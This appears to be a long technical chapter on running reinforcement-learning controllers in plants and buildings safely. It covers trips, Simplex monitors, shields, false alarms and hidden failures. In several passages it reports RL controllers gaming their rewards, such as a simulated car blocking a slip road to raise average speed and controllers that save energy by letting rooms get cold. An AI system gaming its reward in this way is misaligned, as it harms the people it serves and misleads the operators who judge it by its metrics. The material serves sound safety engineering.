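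Operators are still necessary because a trip reacts only to conditions that an engineer specified beforehand, while an operator can notice a pump that sounds wrong. The trip, however, works as well at 4 a.m. as at noon. Suppose, for illustration, that operators miss one dangerous situation in ten and trips miss one in twenty. If they miss them for unrelated reasons, both will miss one situation in 200. If they rely on the same faulty sensor, both will fail together much more often.

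### Six conditions for a trip

On the hot afternoon described earlier, two chillers at full power could no longer hold the water at 44°F, and it warmed by 1°F an hour towards its limit of 45°F. The table shows how six common trip conditions would have worked that day.

| Trip condition | On the hot afternoon |
|---|---|
| A reading crosses its limit | Trips an hour after the warming starts, at 45°F |
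| A reading is about to cross its limit | A straight-line forecast half an hour ahead trips at 44.5°F; the RL controller's own forecast, based on milder days, does not trip |
| The RL controller produces no permitted action | Does not trip, because some actions still appear to respect the limits |
| Readings are missing or implausible | Does not trip, because the sensors are working |
| The RL controller's predictions are very uncertain | May trip, but networks trained on the same mild days can agree on a wrong answer |
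| The state is unlike the training data | Trips once the outdoor temperature passes the highest in the data, perhaps before the water starts to warm |

BCOOLER automatically returned control to the fallback rules when it broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount, or when it failed to produce an action because of a bug or conflicting limits. Luo and colleagues do not say how large the tolerable amount was or how many times each kind of failure happened.

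Some tolerance makes sense because the fallback controller breaks limits too. At BCOOLER's sites, the rule-based controller broke them about as often as BCOOLER did, partly because some limits were too tight for either controller. Tripping on every small breach would often have handed the plant to a controller that was about to break the same limit. The trip point, including the tolerance, still has to lie inside the region from which the fallback controller can recover.

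Limits can also change during operation. One of BCOOLER's temperature limits was calculated from six other quantities, some measured live and some set by the facility manager. A faulty sensor could raise that limit and prevent a trip, so the control system should also have a fixed ceiling that no sensor can change.

A forecast gives earlier warning but is sensitive to noise. If the thermometer's readings vary by 0.1°F from one five-minute step to the next, a slope calculated from two readings can be wrong by 1.2°F an hour, and a forecast half an hour ahead by 0.6°F. Fitting the slope to an hour of readings reduces this error but reacts more slowly to a sudden change. The plant's control system can do this calculation without the RL software, so it still works when the RL controller's own forecast is wrong.

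Luo and colleagues repeatedly found bad data at BCOOLER's sites, including missing values, sudden jumps, physically impossible readings and sensors whose units differed from those in the limits. A unit error can disable a trip, since a sensor that reports 7 (in °C) will never exceed a limit of 45 (in °F). When a reading was missing, BCOOLER could use the most recent value from a short period before, and its software caught many other faults automatically. The team found some faults only by watching BCOOLER closely or noticing that it had lost control of the plant.

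A plant can check each reading against a plausible range, a maximum rate of change and a maximum time without any change. It can also compare sensors that should agree. For example, when a single chiller is running, the water leaving it should be about as cold as the water in the main supply pipe. If an important reading fails a check, removing the learning controller helps only if the fallback controller can work without that reading. Otherwise the plant needs a person to take over or a fixed set of cautious commands.

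### BCOOLER's margin for uncertainty

BCOOLER's filter added one standard deviation to each predicted reading, so it could reject an action because of uncertainty alone. Suppose BCOOLER's ten networks predict, on average, a highest water temperature of 44.2°F for one candidate action, and the limit is 45°F. If the standard deviation is 0.5°F, the sum is 44.7°F and the candidate passes. If it is 1.0°F, the sum is 45.2°F and BCOOLER drops the candidate. The candidate fails whenever the standard deviation exceeds 0.8°F.

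This filter is milder than a trip because dropping one candidate usually leaves thousands of others, and BCOOLER gave up control only when none remained. On a very unusual day, the networks might disagree so much about every candidate that the filter would remove them all and so act as an uncertainty trip.

Engineers can make the filter stricter by adding two standard deviations instead of one. The candidate with a standard deviation of 0.5°F would then fail, at 45.2°F. If prediction errors followed a bell curve and the standard deviation measured them correctly, a candidate that only just passed the filter would break the limit about 16% of the time with one standard deviation and about 2% with two. The stricter filter also leaves fewer candidates and returns control to the fallback rules more often.

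The real figures are probably worse than 16% and 2%. BCOOLER's ten networks had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the examples, so they could easily make the same mistake. The search makes this more serious because warmer water usually saves energy, and searching up to 100,000 candidates for the lowest energy use therefore tends to find those whose temperature the networks underestimate.

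### Tripping on uncertainty

In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, Zhang (2026) used uncertainty as a direct trigger for handing control from an RL controller to a fallback optimiser. The RL controller ran generators, batteries and transformers in a simulated electricity network. The optimiser calculated the cheapest settings within the limits, one step at a time.

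The method measures how unpredictable a result is separately from how unfamiliar the situation is, rather than combining both in one number. Several networks each predict a range of possible results for an action, and only disagreement between them triggers the fallback. To illustrate with invented figures, if all the networks predict a cost between 80 and 120, the result is hard to foresee, but the networks agree and the situation is probably familiar. If one predicts 95 to 100 and another 130 to 135, each range is narrow but the networks disagree, which suggests that they had little similar training data.

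Zhang set the threshold as follows:

1. Take data from outside the training set and find the states from which the RL controller did much worse than a reference controller.
2. Record how strongly the networks disagree in each of these bad states.
3. Choose the share of bad states that the trip may miss, such as 10%, and set the threshold so that the rest lie at or above it.
4. In operation, use the optimiser whenever disagreement reaches the threshold.

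With a permitted share of 10%, the fallback took over on 75.8% of test days and removed 94.0% of the extra cost of broken limits, measured against the reference controller. With 20%, it took over on 61.5% of days and removed 88.0%. These high rates partly reflect the tests, which included heatwave-like surges in demand, cloudy spells and falsified sensor readings. They also follow from the method, which limits how many bad states the trip may miss but not how many good states may set it off. A plant adopting the method should first run the threshold on a few months of ordinary data and count the trips.

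Zhang also compared disagreement with four standard measures of how far a state lies from the training data. With thresholds set to catch 95% of unusual days, the best version of Zhang's method wrongly flagged 5.8% of ordinary days, and the standard measures wrongly flagged 5.9 to 8.4%.

The measures differed much more in how well they ranked unusual days by the resulting harm. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, disagreement scored 0.61 for lost reward, while the standard measures scored between −0.22 and −0.16. Unusual days are often harmless, so a trigger based only on distance from the training data will cause needless trips.

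It is reasonable for a plant to use both checks. The plant's control system can compare a few important readings, such as outdoor temperature and cooling load, with their ranges in the training data. The RL software can send the disagreement among its networks with every request, and the control system can compare it with a threshold. The range check still works if all the networks make the same mistake.

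### Simplex: checking the state of the plant

These trip conditions reduce risk but don't guarantee safety. The Simplex architecture, which combines a monitor with a simple trusted controller, can guarantee that the plant stays within its limits whatever the learned controller does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes commands, but they reach the equipment only while the monitor allows it. The trusted controller can do the same job less well, or just bring the plant to a safe state and hold it there.

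The guarantee holds only if the monitor hands over control while the plant is inside the recoverable region. It also assumes that the sensors measure the plant's state accurately and that the plant still behaves like the model engineers used to calculate the region.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* reports a test on a real pendulum that a motor had to keep balanced upright. The monitor calculated an index that was 0 at the balance point and 1 at the edge of the region from which the trusted controller could recover. It checked the index every two milliseconds, and also checked whether the neural network was sending fresh commands. When somebody pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the trusted controller, which steadied the pendulum, and then returned control to the network.

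The full guarantee requires the monitor to predict the next state, because one bad command could take the pendulum out of the region. The developers omitted this step because computing time was short and their estimate of the region was cautious enough to leave some room. To support that choice, they sampled points on the region's edge in simulation, varying the pendulum's properties by 5%, and found none from which the trusted controller failed. These tests are decent evidence but weaker than a proof.

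*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) makes this region less restrictive for mobile robots by using several trusted controllers instead of one. The software calculates the safe region for the current conditions and can switch between the trusted controllers during a recovery. It kept the system safe when the researchers injected faults. A chiller plant could similarly use separate fallback rules for summer and winter, each with its own limits.

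### Shielding: checking each action

A *shield* blocks or replaces single actions and leaves the RL controller in charge. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes three ways to do this. The shield can restrict the RL controller's choice to safe actions, replace an unsafe action with a safe one, or change it to the nearest safe one. For example, if the highest safe setpoint is 45°F and the RL controller requests 47°F, the nearest safe action is 45°F.

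A shield can guarantee that the system never enters a forbidden state only if the system starts in a safe state, the model covers everything each action could lead to, and a safe action is available from every state the shield allows. BCOOLER's limits on actions met this standard, but its limits on readings, which relied on forecasts, did not.

Many shields act only at the last moment. Jin and colleagues warn that this can make a system oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck there. They demonstrated the second problem in a small grid world by placing new obstacles across the shortest path to a goal after software had learned it. An ordinary shield replaced each dangerous move with "stop", so the software never hit an obstacle but never reached the goal. A plant could get stuck in the same way if its shield replaced every bad command with the previous one, which on the hot afternoon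 would have amounted to a pause.

Jin and colleagues' predictive shield checks whether the planned moves will stay safe for several steps. If they won't, it simulates the moves it would allow and chooses the most promising. Looking one step ahead was enough to get around the obstacles on a path about 6% longer than the best one. Looking two steps ahead cut the excess to 5% but raised the computing time per move from 1.2 to 1.8 seconds. The ordinary shield did best in another test, where a closed gate opened after a few moves, because stopping in front of the gate happened to be the right choice.

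These were grids of at most 49 squares, with a safety model that the researchers supplied. Jin and colleagues note that a single moving obstacle could be in any of 25 squares after three steps, which would leave little room for safe moves. A plant with changing weather and demand has a similar problem, and few plants have a suitable model.

A shield is most useful for limits that a few lines of code can check, such as a maximum change in setpoint per step. It corrects an occasional bad command without the disturbance of transferring control. But it can hide the fact that an RL controller needs constant correction, so the control system should count the corrections and trip the controller if there are too many, such as more than three in an hour.

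### A wrapper that trusts the RL controller's own estimates

Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, propose a switching rule that needs no model of the plant. The rule wraps a finished RL controller and uses that controller's own estimate of how good the current state is. If the estimate has risen by a set amount above a stored reference value, the RL controller acts and the new estimate becomes the reference. Otherwise the fallback controller acts, except in some steps where the RL controller is allowed to act at random, with a probability that decreases over time.

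The estimate has a maximum, so it can pass the reference only a limited number of times. Eventually the fallback controller acts alone, and the combination reaches its goal whenever the fallback would have. Malaniya and colleagues tested this in four simulated tasks. In one, a motor had to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. A well-trained RL controller succeeded in 77% of trials, with an average score of −341. The fallback always succeeded but scored −373. With the wrapper on a cautious setting, the combination also always succeeded and scored −203, although the RL controller supplied only 15% of the actions.

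The results were worse with a badly trained controller. An underwater vehicle had to reach an opening while avoiding a contaminated zone. With the same cautious setting, it reached the opening in every trial but scored −1,889, against −660 for the fallback alone. The wrapper guarantees that the system reaches its goal, but Malaniya and colleagues state that it does not detect or prevent limit violations on the way. In a plant, the wrapper might let the water reach 48°F before bringing it back to 44°F.

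The wrapper can also be very sensitive to its settings. In a task with a mobile robot and a well-trained controller, the robot reached the goal in 98% of trials when the wrapper was set to give the RL controller at least half of the steps on average. Raising that share to 70% cut the success rate to 6%. Engineers should adjust any such threshold on a live plant in small steps.

### False trips

An RL controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If a trip condition raises a false alarm in 0.5% of them, it causes about 1.4 false trips a day. A false alarm rate of 0.5% is easy to reach. If each of BCOOLER's 50 readings were briefly missing in one step out of 10,000, at least one would be missing in about 0.5% of steps.

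So many false trips would waste some energy, but their effect on operators is worse. If the plant has one real problem a month, about 43 of every 44 trips are false. Operators who re-enable the controller without checking for a problem will nearly always be right, so they may do the same when the problem is real.

The usual remedy is to trip only after three alarms in a row. If false alarms are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.005³, and a false trip happens about once in 76 years. But they are seldom independent, because a dirty sensor or an unusual afternoon affects many steps. Suppose the overall rate is still 0.5%, but after one false alarm the next step has an 80% chance of another.

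| Rule | False trips if alarms are independent | False trips if alarms cluster | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip on one alarm | 1.4 a day | One every 3.5 days | None |
| Trip on three in a row | One in 76 years | One every 5.4 days | 10 minutes |

When alarms cluster, the three-in-a-row rule removes only about a third of the false trips, and it delays every real trip by 10 minutes. That delay adds less than 0.2°F in a chiller plant where the water warms by 1°F an hour, but 4°C in a process that warms by 0.4°C a minute.

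Where a limit is important enough to justify three sensors, the control system can trip when any two of them show that it has been crossed. If each sensor independently gives a false alarm in 0.5% of steps, this rule causes a false trip about once in 46 days. It adds no delay and keeps working when one sensor sticks. It doesn't help with uncertainty alarms, because they all come from the same networks.

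A crossed limit should trip the controller at once, with a margin or a second sensor to guard against noise. If the process is slow, the control system can wait for confirmation before tripping on high uncertainty, holding the last setpoints for one or two steps. Engineers can estimate the false-trip rate beforehand by running the trip conditions in shadow mode, which logs alarms without tripping the controller.

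### Re-enabling after a trip

According to *Neural Simplex Architecture*, the original Simplex designs left the trusted controller in charge permanently after a switch. More recent designs give control back. For example, the monitor in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) does so once the system is safe and stable. The two plants with the best-documented rules made opposite choices about returning control.

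After a manual removal, BCOOLER did not resume control until a person turned its switch back on. Luo and colleagues do not say whether the same rule applied after an automatic removal.

Lademann and colleagues report that at the ETA Research Factory in Darmstadt, the local controller switched back to rule-based control whenever the temperature in the middle of a storage tank left a set range. The range was 45 to 85°C when the factory was in production and 40 to 85°C when it was only heating the building. The RL controller took over again automatically as soon as the temperature was back in range.

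With automatic resumption, nobody has to be on site at night, and a short disturbance interrupts the RL controller's savings only briefly. The ETA arrangement is sensible for a research factory with a slow process and engineers who study the data afterwards. Another plant would have to solve some problems before copying it.

Automatic removal can cause repeated switching between controllers. Suppose the RL controller cools the tank by 0.5°C in each three-minute step and the rule-based controller warms it at the same rate. If the RL controller trips below 45°C and resumes at 45°C, control changes hands every three minutes, with ten trips an hour. If it resumes only at 50°C, there is one trip every 66 minutes. The pendulum's monitor also had a gap between its thresholds, tripping the network at an index of 1 and letting it resume only below 0.1.

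As another test, *Neural Simplex Architecture* suggests simulating the learned controller for some time ahead and returning control to it only if it would not trip again. A plant without a simulator can instead leave the RL controller in shadow mode for an hour after a trip and check whether its requests would have set off any alarm. This check is weaker because the fallback controller shapes the plant's state during that hour.

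A wider gap protects the machines, but the plant in the example still has about 22 trips a day because the RL controller still drains the tank. At ETA, the engine manufacturer also asks for an average run of at least three hours. The RL controller had to keep an engine on for that long, and one of its inputs was the time each engine had been running. This should also have stopped it from switching off an engine that the rules had just started, and other plants can do the same.

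The trip can also activate when nothing is wrong with the controller. A tank at 42°C is within range while the ETA factory is only heating the building, but out of range once production starts. The RL controller may cause a trip every working morning unless it learns to heat the tank in advance.

If the RL controller resumes silently, nobody may find out that it was removed. Suppose it drains the tank every morning. The rules take over at 05:30, reheat the tank, and hand back at 06:10. When the day shift arrives, the display shows RL control and a normal temperature. After 30 days, there have been 30 trips and 20 hours under the rules, but no operator has taken over. Counting only manual takeovers would give an upper limit of one every 240 hours (720 ÷ 3), although the RL controller is removed once a day. The energy figures for RL control would also include the hours when the rules ran the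 plant. Lademann and colleagues do not report how many times the rules stepped in during their three-day test, so their results for RL control may include periods when the rules were in control.

A workable compromise is to base who may re-enable the controller on what caused the trip. These rules are a matter of judgement, and a person should handle every trip in the first weeks of closed-loop operation.

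| Cause of the trip | Who re-enables | What has to be true first |
|---|---|---|
| Short gap in the data | The control system, at most twice a day | The data have been complete for 30 minutes |
| High uncertainty or an unfamiliar state | An operator | Conditions are back within the record, and an hour in shadow mode raised no alarm |
| A limit crossed | An operator, with an engineer's agreement | The engineer can explain the breach, and the plant is well inside its limits |
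| No permitted action | An engineer | Someone has found the bug or the conflicting limits |

Automatic switches on overhead power lines have long worked as described in the first row. They reconnect the line after a brief fault, such as a branch touching it, but after a few failed attempts they stay open until a crew arrives, so a lasting fault gets noticed. A plant can also show the number of trips in the past week next to the sign that identifies who is in control, so the day shift sees the 05:30 trip even though the controller has already resumed.

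## Unexpected behaviour that metrics miss

Trips, prediction errors and savings figures measure what an engineer chose in advance, so an RL controller can do well on all of them and still run the plant in a way nobody expected. The unexpected behaviour may be an improvement or a fault that the figures hide. People have to look at what the controller does, as well as at its results, to tell which.

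### Accurate predictions that ignored the settings

BCOOLER's early networks predicted energy use accurately without using the settings that BCOOLER was supposed to choose. The fallback rules had hardly varied those settings in the historical data, so the weather and the cooling load were enough for a good prediction.

A network can ignore the setpoint and lose little accuracy. Suppose the rules held the chilled water at 44°F in 98 hours out of 100 and at 45°F in the other two, and each degree changes the plant's power use by 10 kW. A network that ignores the setpoint is then wrong by 10 kW in two hours out of 100, which adds 0.2 kW to its average error. That is hard to notice if the plant's power use swings between 300 and 900 kW with the weather. But when BCOOLER compares 42°F with 46°F, the true difference is 40 kW and the network predicts none. Testing the network on more data from the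 same rules would not reveal the problem, because those data contain the same settings.

Luo and colleagues exposed the problem by changing one setting at a time, a test that works only if somebody knows how the networks should respond. In records from hours with similar outdoor conditions, two chillers used more power than one when the buildings needed about 200 tons of cooling (700 kW), and less than one when they needed 800 tons. When the developers took a record with two chillers running and changed only the number of chillers to one, the early networks' output did not change.

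The main remedy was to give each part of the network fewer inputs, chosen so that its predictions had to depend on the settings. This sometimes raised the ordinary prediction error, which the developers accepted because a controller depends more on estimating the effects of its actions correctly than on an accurate forecast. Even then, the networks could not learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use, although those pumps draw a lot of power. That was one reason for leaving data from rule-based control out of training.

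Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, found a worse version of this problem while developing an RL controller for cooling valves at two hotels. Their first simulator predicted what a valve would do by looking up similar moments in the building's records. The existing controls open a valve when a room gets warm, so warm rooms and open valves occur together in the records. For some rooms, the simulator reproduced this pattern instead of the cooling that an open valve causes. In a check of 45 units, it also predicted that energy use would fall as the valve opened on 26 of them. A controller trained on those units could learn that opening a valve saves energy.

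The data from the Indiana house also had too little variety, because the thermostat had mostly stayed at a constant setting. Mulayim and colleagues found that some versions of their model predicted the indoor temperature better than the version they eventually chose. But when they simulated an hour of full heating, those versions predicted far too little warming.

Tests like these only check relationships that an expert already knows. BCOOLER's few dozen tests came from cooling engineers and old records, so they could not cover combinations of settings that were new to the engineers and missing from the records. The tests also need repeating, because a model that keeps learning can go wrong later. During the month in Indiana, the model's estimate of how much sunshine warms the house drifted below zero, which would mean that sunshine cooled it. The controller kept saving energy, so the error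 did not show up in the savings.

### Hours that the savings figure leaves out

BCOOLER's savings figures exclude the two hours after each daily change of controller, when the plant was adjusting to a new set of commands. Excluding these hours was fair for the comparison, but nobody published how much energy the plant used or how warm the water became during them.

A gap like this can make a controller look better than it is. If a controller lets the water warm by a degree in its last hour, the energy it saves is counted, but the energy the other controller uses to cool the water again in the next two hours is not. Luo and colleagues report no such behaviour, and BCOOLER could not have planned it because its forecast reached only 15 minutes ahead. However, the figures alone would not be enough to rule it out.

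In permanent use, the gap matters more when control changes more often. A plant that changes controllers once a month can ignore it. With the 1.4 false trips a day in the earlier example, control changes about 2.8 times a day, and the savings figure leaves out up to 5.6 hours a day. Engineers can report those hours separately, with the energy used and the highest temperature reached after each change.

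Matching hours by weather and load can also exclude important hours from the comparison. The hottest afternoon of the summer, probably the one operators would most want to know about, happens under only one controller. If the other controller never ran in similar conditions, that afternoon has no match and is left out.

### A 47°F setpoint under a 45°F limit

BCOOLER's 47°F setpoint compensated for a chiller sensor that read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the 45°F limit applied. Luo and colleagues count this among the improvements that BCOOLER discovered.

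The following is an inference, because they do not discuss the opposite case. When two sensors disagree, the disagreement does not show which one is wrong. The table gives the water temperature in both cases.

| Faulty sensor | Chiller set to 45°F | Chiller set to 47°F |
|---|---|---|
| The chiller's, reading 2°F too high | Supply sensor reads 43°F; the water is at 43°F | Supply sensor reads 45°F; the water is at 45°F |
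| The supply pipe's, reading 2°F too low | Supply sensor reads 43°F; the water is at 45°F | Supply sensor reads 45°F; the water is at 47°F |

BCOOLER would behave the same way in both rows because the readings are the same. If the supply sensor is the faulty one, the building gets water 2°F over the limit, but the log shows no breach, no trip activates, and energy use falls because warmer water takes less work to produce. Luo and colleagues' plots show a sudden jump when someone recalibrated the chillers' sensors, so those sensors were at fault at least once, but they may not always be.

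The fault would come to light when a technician recalibrated the supply sensor. Its reading would jump from 45°F to 47°F and the RL controller would trip. The controller would seem to have just malfunctioned, even though the water had been too warm for weeks.

An RL controller that saves energy tends to settle at its limit, so any error in the sensor that defines the limit becomes a real breach. Conventional rules that keep the water 2°F colder than necessary waste energy, but they also protect against such errors. Engineers can restore some of that protection by subtracting the sensor's plausible error from the limit. With an error of up to 2°F, the RL controller's limit would be 43°F. They could instead add a third thermometer, which costs far less than the energy the stricter limit would waste.

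### Ninety simulated days and three real ones

In simulation, the RL controller at the ETA Research Factory in Darmstadt outperformed the rule-based controller on cost, supply temperature, efficiency and emissions. The table gives all five measures that Lademann and colleagues report. The supply temperature figure is the shortfall below the target, and the run time is for the engines that produce heat and power.

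| Measure | Rules, simulated | RL, simulated | Rules, live | RL, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Supply shortfall (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average engine run (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| Emissions (g CO₂/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In the live test, the RL controller kept only its lead on emissions, which shrank from 9% to about 1%. The researchers had trained it on seven-day periods to cover both weekdays and weekends, but the live test lasted only three days.

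The two live runs also began with different temperatures in the heat stores, which could account for the difference in cost. A run that starts with stored heat worth 4% of its total demand gets that heat free. That saves about 0.3 ct out of 8.3 ct, which is the whole gap between the two controllers. Lademann and colleagues designed their measures to make unequal runs comparable, but confirming a gap this small would still take a longer test.

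The temperature shortfall is harder to attribute to a cold start. If the measure is a plain average over time, an extra 2.4 K over 72 hours comes to about 173 degree-hours. A cold start would have to leave the water 10 K too cool for about 17 hours to produce that, so the RL controller probably did supply water that was too cool.

The controller's odd habits of leaving one of the two engines idle and constantly switching the heat store had already appeared in simulation. A heat store lets a factory run its engines, which generate electricity, when electricity prices are high, but the controller never started one of them. Lademann and colleagues suggest three reasons: the controller had no forecasts of prices or demand, the reward may not have favoured long-term costs enough, and the training gave later rewards too little weight. An engineer who saw only the simulated cost, 18% lower than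 under the rules, would have had no reason to ask about the idle engine.

The simulator had also passed a two-day test, in which its totals for electricity and gas were within 6% and 5% of the measured ones. This test may not justify trusting a saving of 18%, because the measurements probably came from ordinary operation. If so, the test could not show how well the simulator handled a store that switched back and forth all the time. Several of the simulator's adjusted values had also ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, which often means that one quantity is compensating for an error in another.

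Results from live plants are still rare. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a 2020 review by Wang and Hong, which found that only 11% of studies of RL in building control had reached a real building. Lademann and colleagues write that most work on industrial energy systems still stops at simulation.

### Controllers that passed every threshold and lost the operators

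Liveline, the factory control company, chooses between candidate RL controllers with a score that includes the operators' likely reaction. Gu and colleagues give the formula:

score = 0.3 × reward + 0.2 × *C*pk − 0.5 × deviation

Here *C*pk measures how consistent the product is, and the deviation is the difference between the controller's setpoints and those people had used in the same situations. The company tuned the three weights at one plant, using records of which controllers the operators had accepted.

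Liveline turned off the deviation penalty at one site for six months. During that time, operators overrode 23% of the controllers, although all of them had passed the accuracy and consistency thresholds. Gu and colleagues conclude that a controller needs to account explicitly for operators' trust.

The evidence for the size of the effect is weak. The sample was 15 controllers, but three of 15 would be 20% and four would be 27%, so the reported 23% must have some other basis, perhaps three out of 13. With so few controllers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 55%. The paper also gives no rate for the same site with the penalty switched on, so nobody can say how many overrides the penalty prevented. Everyone who wrote the paper works for Liveline, which has an interest in the result. Still, operators did reject several controllers that had good metrics.

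The penalty has a cost of its own. Take two candidates, with illustrative values scaled from 0 to 1:

| | Reward | *C*pk | Deviation | Score with penalty | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Candidate B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Candidate B is better for the product and has the higher reward, but A is selected because of the penalty. If B's unfamiliar settings are a real improvement, the plant loses that improvement and its staff never learn of it. BCOOLER saved energy partly by making the condenser water colder than the rules did, so that the cooling towers worked harder and the chillers worked less. A heavy penalty for departing from the rules would have discouraged this. Staff at Yokkaichi told Yokogawa that they can learn new techniques by watching valve moves that no person would think of.

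The penalty also treats past practice as correct. If operators have always run an extruder hotter than necessary, a controller that does the same will score better. As published, the formula averages the differences before removing their sign, so a controller that sets a temperature 5°C above the usual value half the time and 5°C below it the other half would have a deviation of zero, even though operators would find its behaviour very strange.

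It seems sensible to keep this kind of penalty in the first weeks, when an override is likely and nobody can yet explain the controller's moves, and to reduce it as explanations accumulate. Alternatively, deviation could be left out of the score, and the deviations listed for investigation. An engineer would then choose between A and B, and could look into why B behaves differently.

### Why good figures mislead

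Averages can hide rare events. Luo and colleagues report how often BCOOLER kept within each limit over a whole experiment. If a controller kept within a limit 99.5% of the time for three months, the remaining 0.5% would be about 11 hours. That could be 130 lapses of five minutes, which nobody in the building would feel, or one night without proper cooling in the clinic. Similarly, an average shortfall of 3.5 K at the ETA factory could mean the water was always slightly too cool, or that it was 14 K too cool for a quarter of the time.

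*Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes an extreme case in a traffic simulator, where RL-controlled cars had to merge onto a motorway among human drivers. The reward was the average speed of all the cars. One RL car stopped on the slip road and stayed there, blocking the cars behind it. The cars on the motorway drove fast, so the average speed was high.

A controller's energy savings can look larger than they are if the metric ignores how warm it keeps the rooms. In Indiana, after Mulayim and colleagues adjusted for the weather, the RL controller used 20.9% less energy than a constant thermostat setting. But it kept the house at 18.3°C on average, against 19.9°C with the constant setting. When they also adjusted for the cooler rooms, the saving fell to 8.0%. The saving from a conventional controller that planned ahead with a model of the house fell from 18.1% to 11.3%. The RL controller appeared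 slightly better than the conventional one before the second adjustment and slightly worse after it, although neither difference was statistically significant.

The researchers could measure comfort because the occupants had told them which temperatures they wanted. During the month of RL control, the occupants reported discomfort three times. One report came on the second day, when the controller had let the house get cold. The other two came when the house was at 18°C, exactly the temperature the occupants had requested for that time of day, so a controller that always met their stated preferences would still have left them uncomfortable at times.

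Conditions can also change after a controller is tested. *Property-Driven Evaluation of RL-Controllers in Self-Driving Datacenters* (Chakravarthy, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022) compared controllers for VMware's data centre software, using simulated data. For many sample situations, it calculated whether small input changes could alter a controller's decision. With changes of up to 5%, five controllers trained on different workloads gave similar results. With larger changes, the two that had earned the highest rewards, 134.4 and 133.8, became unstable. The researchers preferred a controller that had scored 132.1.

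Ali and colleagues started running their hotel controller in shadow mode on 104 units in September 2026. The fans of the small room units had always been on in the records, but they were off in 23% of live readings. The controller had also never trained on that type of unit, and it tended to move the valves from one extreme to the other, which guests did not notice because it was in shadow mode.

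A change in conditions can also distort the savings figure. To estimate savings, engineers need to know how much energy the building would have used without the RL controller. At the other hotel, Ali and colleagues' model of this was off by nearly 8% over a 43-day check, because the building was using 26% more energy than a year before at the same outdoor heat and humidity. That error is almost as large as BCOOLER's 9% saving at the university.

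The reward can leave out something that operators care about. Ali and colleagues decided not to reward their controller for using less energy than a target amount, because it could then have earned a high score by closing a valve while the room got hotter. But their penalty for discomfort reached its maximum when a room was 2°C from its target, so it was the same for a room 5°C too warm as for one 2°C too warm. In one series of simulated runs, the controller spent between 11% and 51% of its steps beyond that point, where a small improvement in temperature would not have reduced the penalty.

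A missing penalty in the reward is easy to overlook when the results are good. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner et al., 2025) describes an RL controller trained to run three air compressors in a simulation of a tool factory. Over one representative day, it used about 4% less energy than the factory's own controller. The published reward penalises energy use, frequent switching and pressure above a reference value, but not low pressure. Under that reward alone, the best policy would be to switch off all the compressors, so something else must have kept the pressure up.

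To check the controller beyond its 4% saving, the researchers fixed the pressure at several values and raised the forecast demand step by step from zero to three times the output of the largest compressor. At lower pressures, the controller increased the output as demand rose and brought in extra compressors at clear thresholds, as an operator would. This test takes little effort and needs no live plant. It gives more reason to trust the controller than a single day's saving does, although it covers only situations that the engineers have thought of.

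*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts flawed rewards into three kinds. In a building's plant, the reward may give comfort too little weight, use return air temperature as a stand-in for comfort, or measure comfort in only one part of the building. In the paper's simulations, training on a flawed reward led to poor results on the true goal in five cases. In four cases, behaviour changed abruptly as the controllers became more capable. Operators who replace an RL controller with a larger one trained on the same reward therefore cannot assume that the new controller will behave like the old one.

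### What to watch besides the results

Engineers can catch many of these problems with data the plant already has. They can use the measures in the table without knowing how the RL controller works internally.

| Watch | How to measure it | Where it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The spread of values for each setting; machines that never run; switches per day | The idle engine at the ETA factory |
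| Disagreement with the fallback controller | The typical and the largest differences for each setting, and their direction | BCOOLER's 47°F setpoint |
| Worst hours | The ten worst hours each week for each limit, and the two hours after each change of control | Whatever lay behind the average shortfall of 3.5 K |
| Operators' and occupants' remarks | A log of calls, complaints and questions, with times | The discomfort at 18°C in Indiana |
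| Overrides and trips | The count, next to the number of unusual actions | Operators who have stopped looking |

The easiest place to start is the record of the controller's actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) describes an RL controller that went from simulation to a real home without further training. The simulation did not model heat from sunshine well. The researchers plotted how often the controller chose each setting in the home. The water from the heat pump stayed close to 34°C throughout, while the valve openings differed from room to room. If a plot like this differs greatly from the same plot in simulation, the engineers should find out why, even if the rooms are comfortable.

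To measure disagreement, the control system can log what the fallback controller would have done at each step. This takes little extra work in a plant that already runs the fallback in the background to keep its timers up to date. This kind of comparison revealed that BCOOLER's limits were too strict.

Ali and colleagues use two such measures for their hotel controller. The first is the distance between its valve position and the one the existing controls chose, reported as a median and a 90th percentile. The second is the share of decisions that go in the physically sensible direction, such as opening the valve further in a room that is too warm, counting only decisions that differ by at least five percentage points. If 300 of 1,000 decisions differ by that much and 255 of those make sense, the share is 85%, and an engineer can review the other 45. Ali and colleagues also set their pass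 marks in advance. For instance, the median distance between a newly trained version and the controller it started from must not exceed five percentage points over four weeks.

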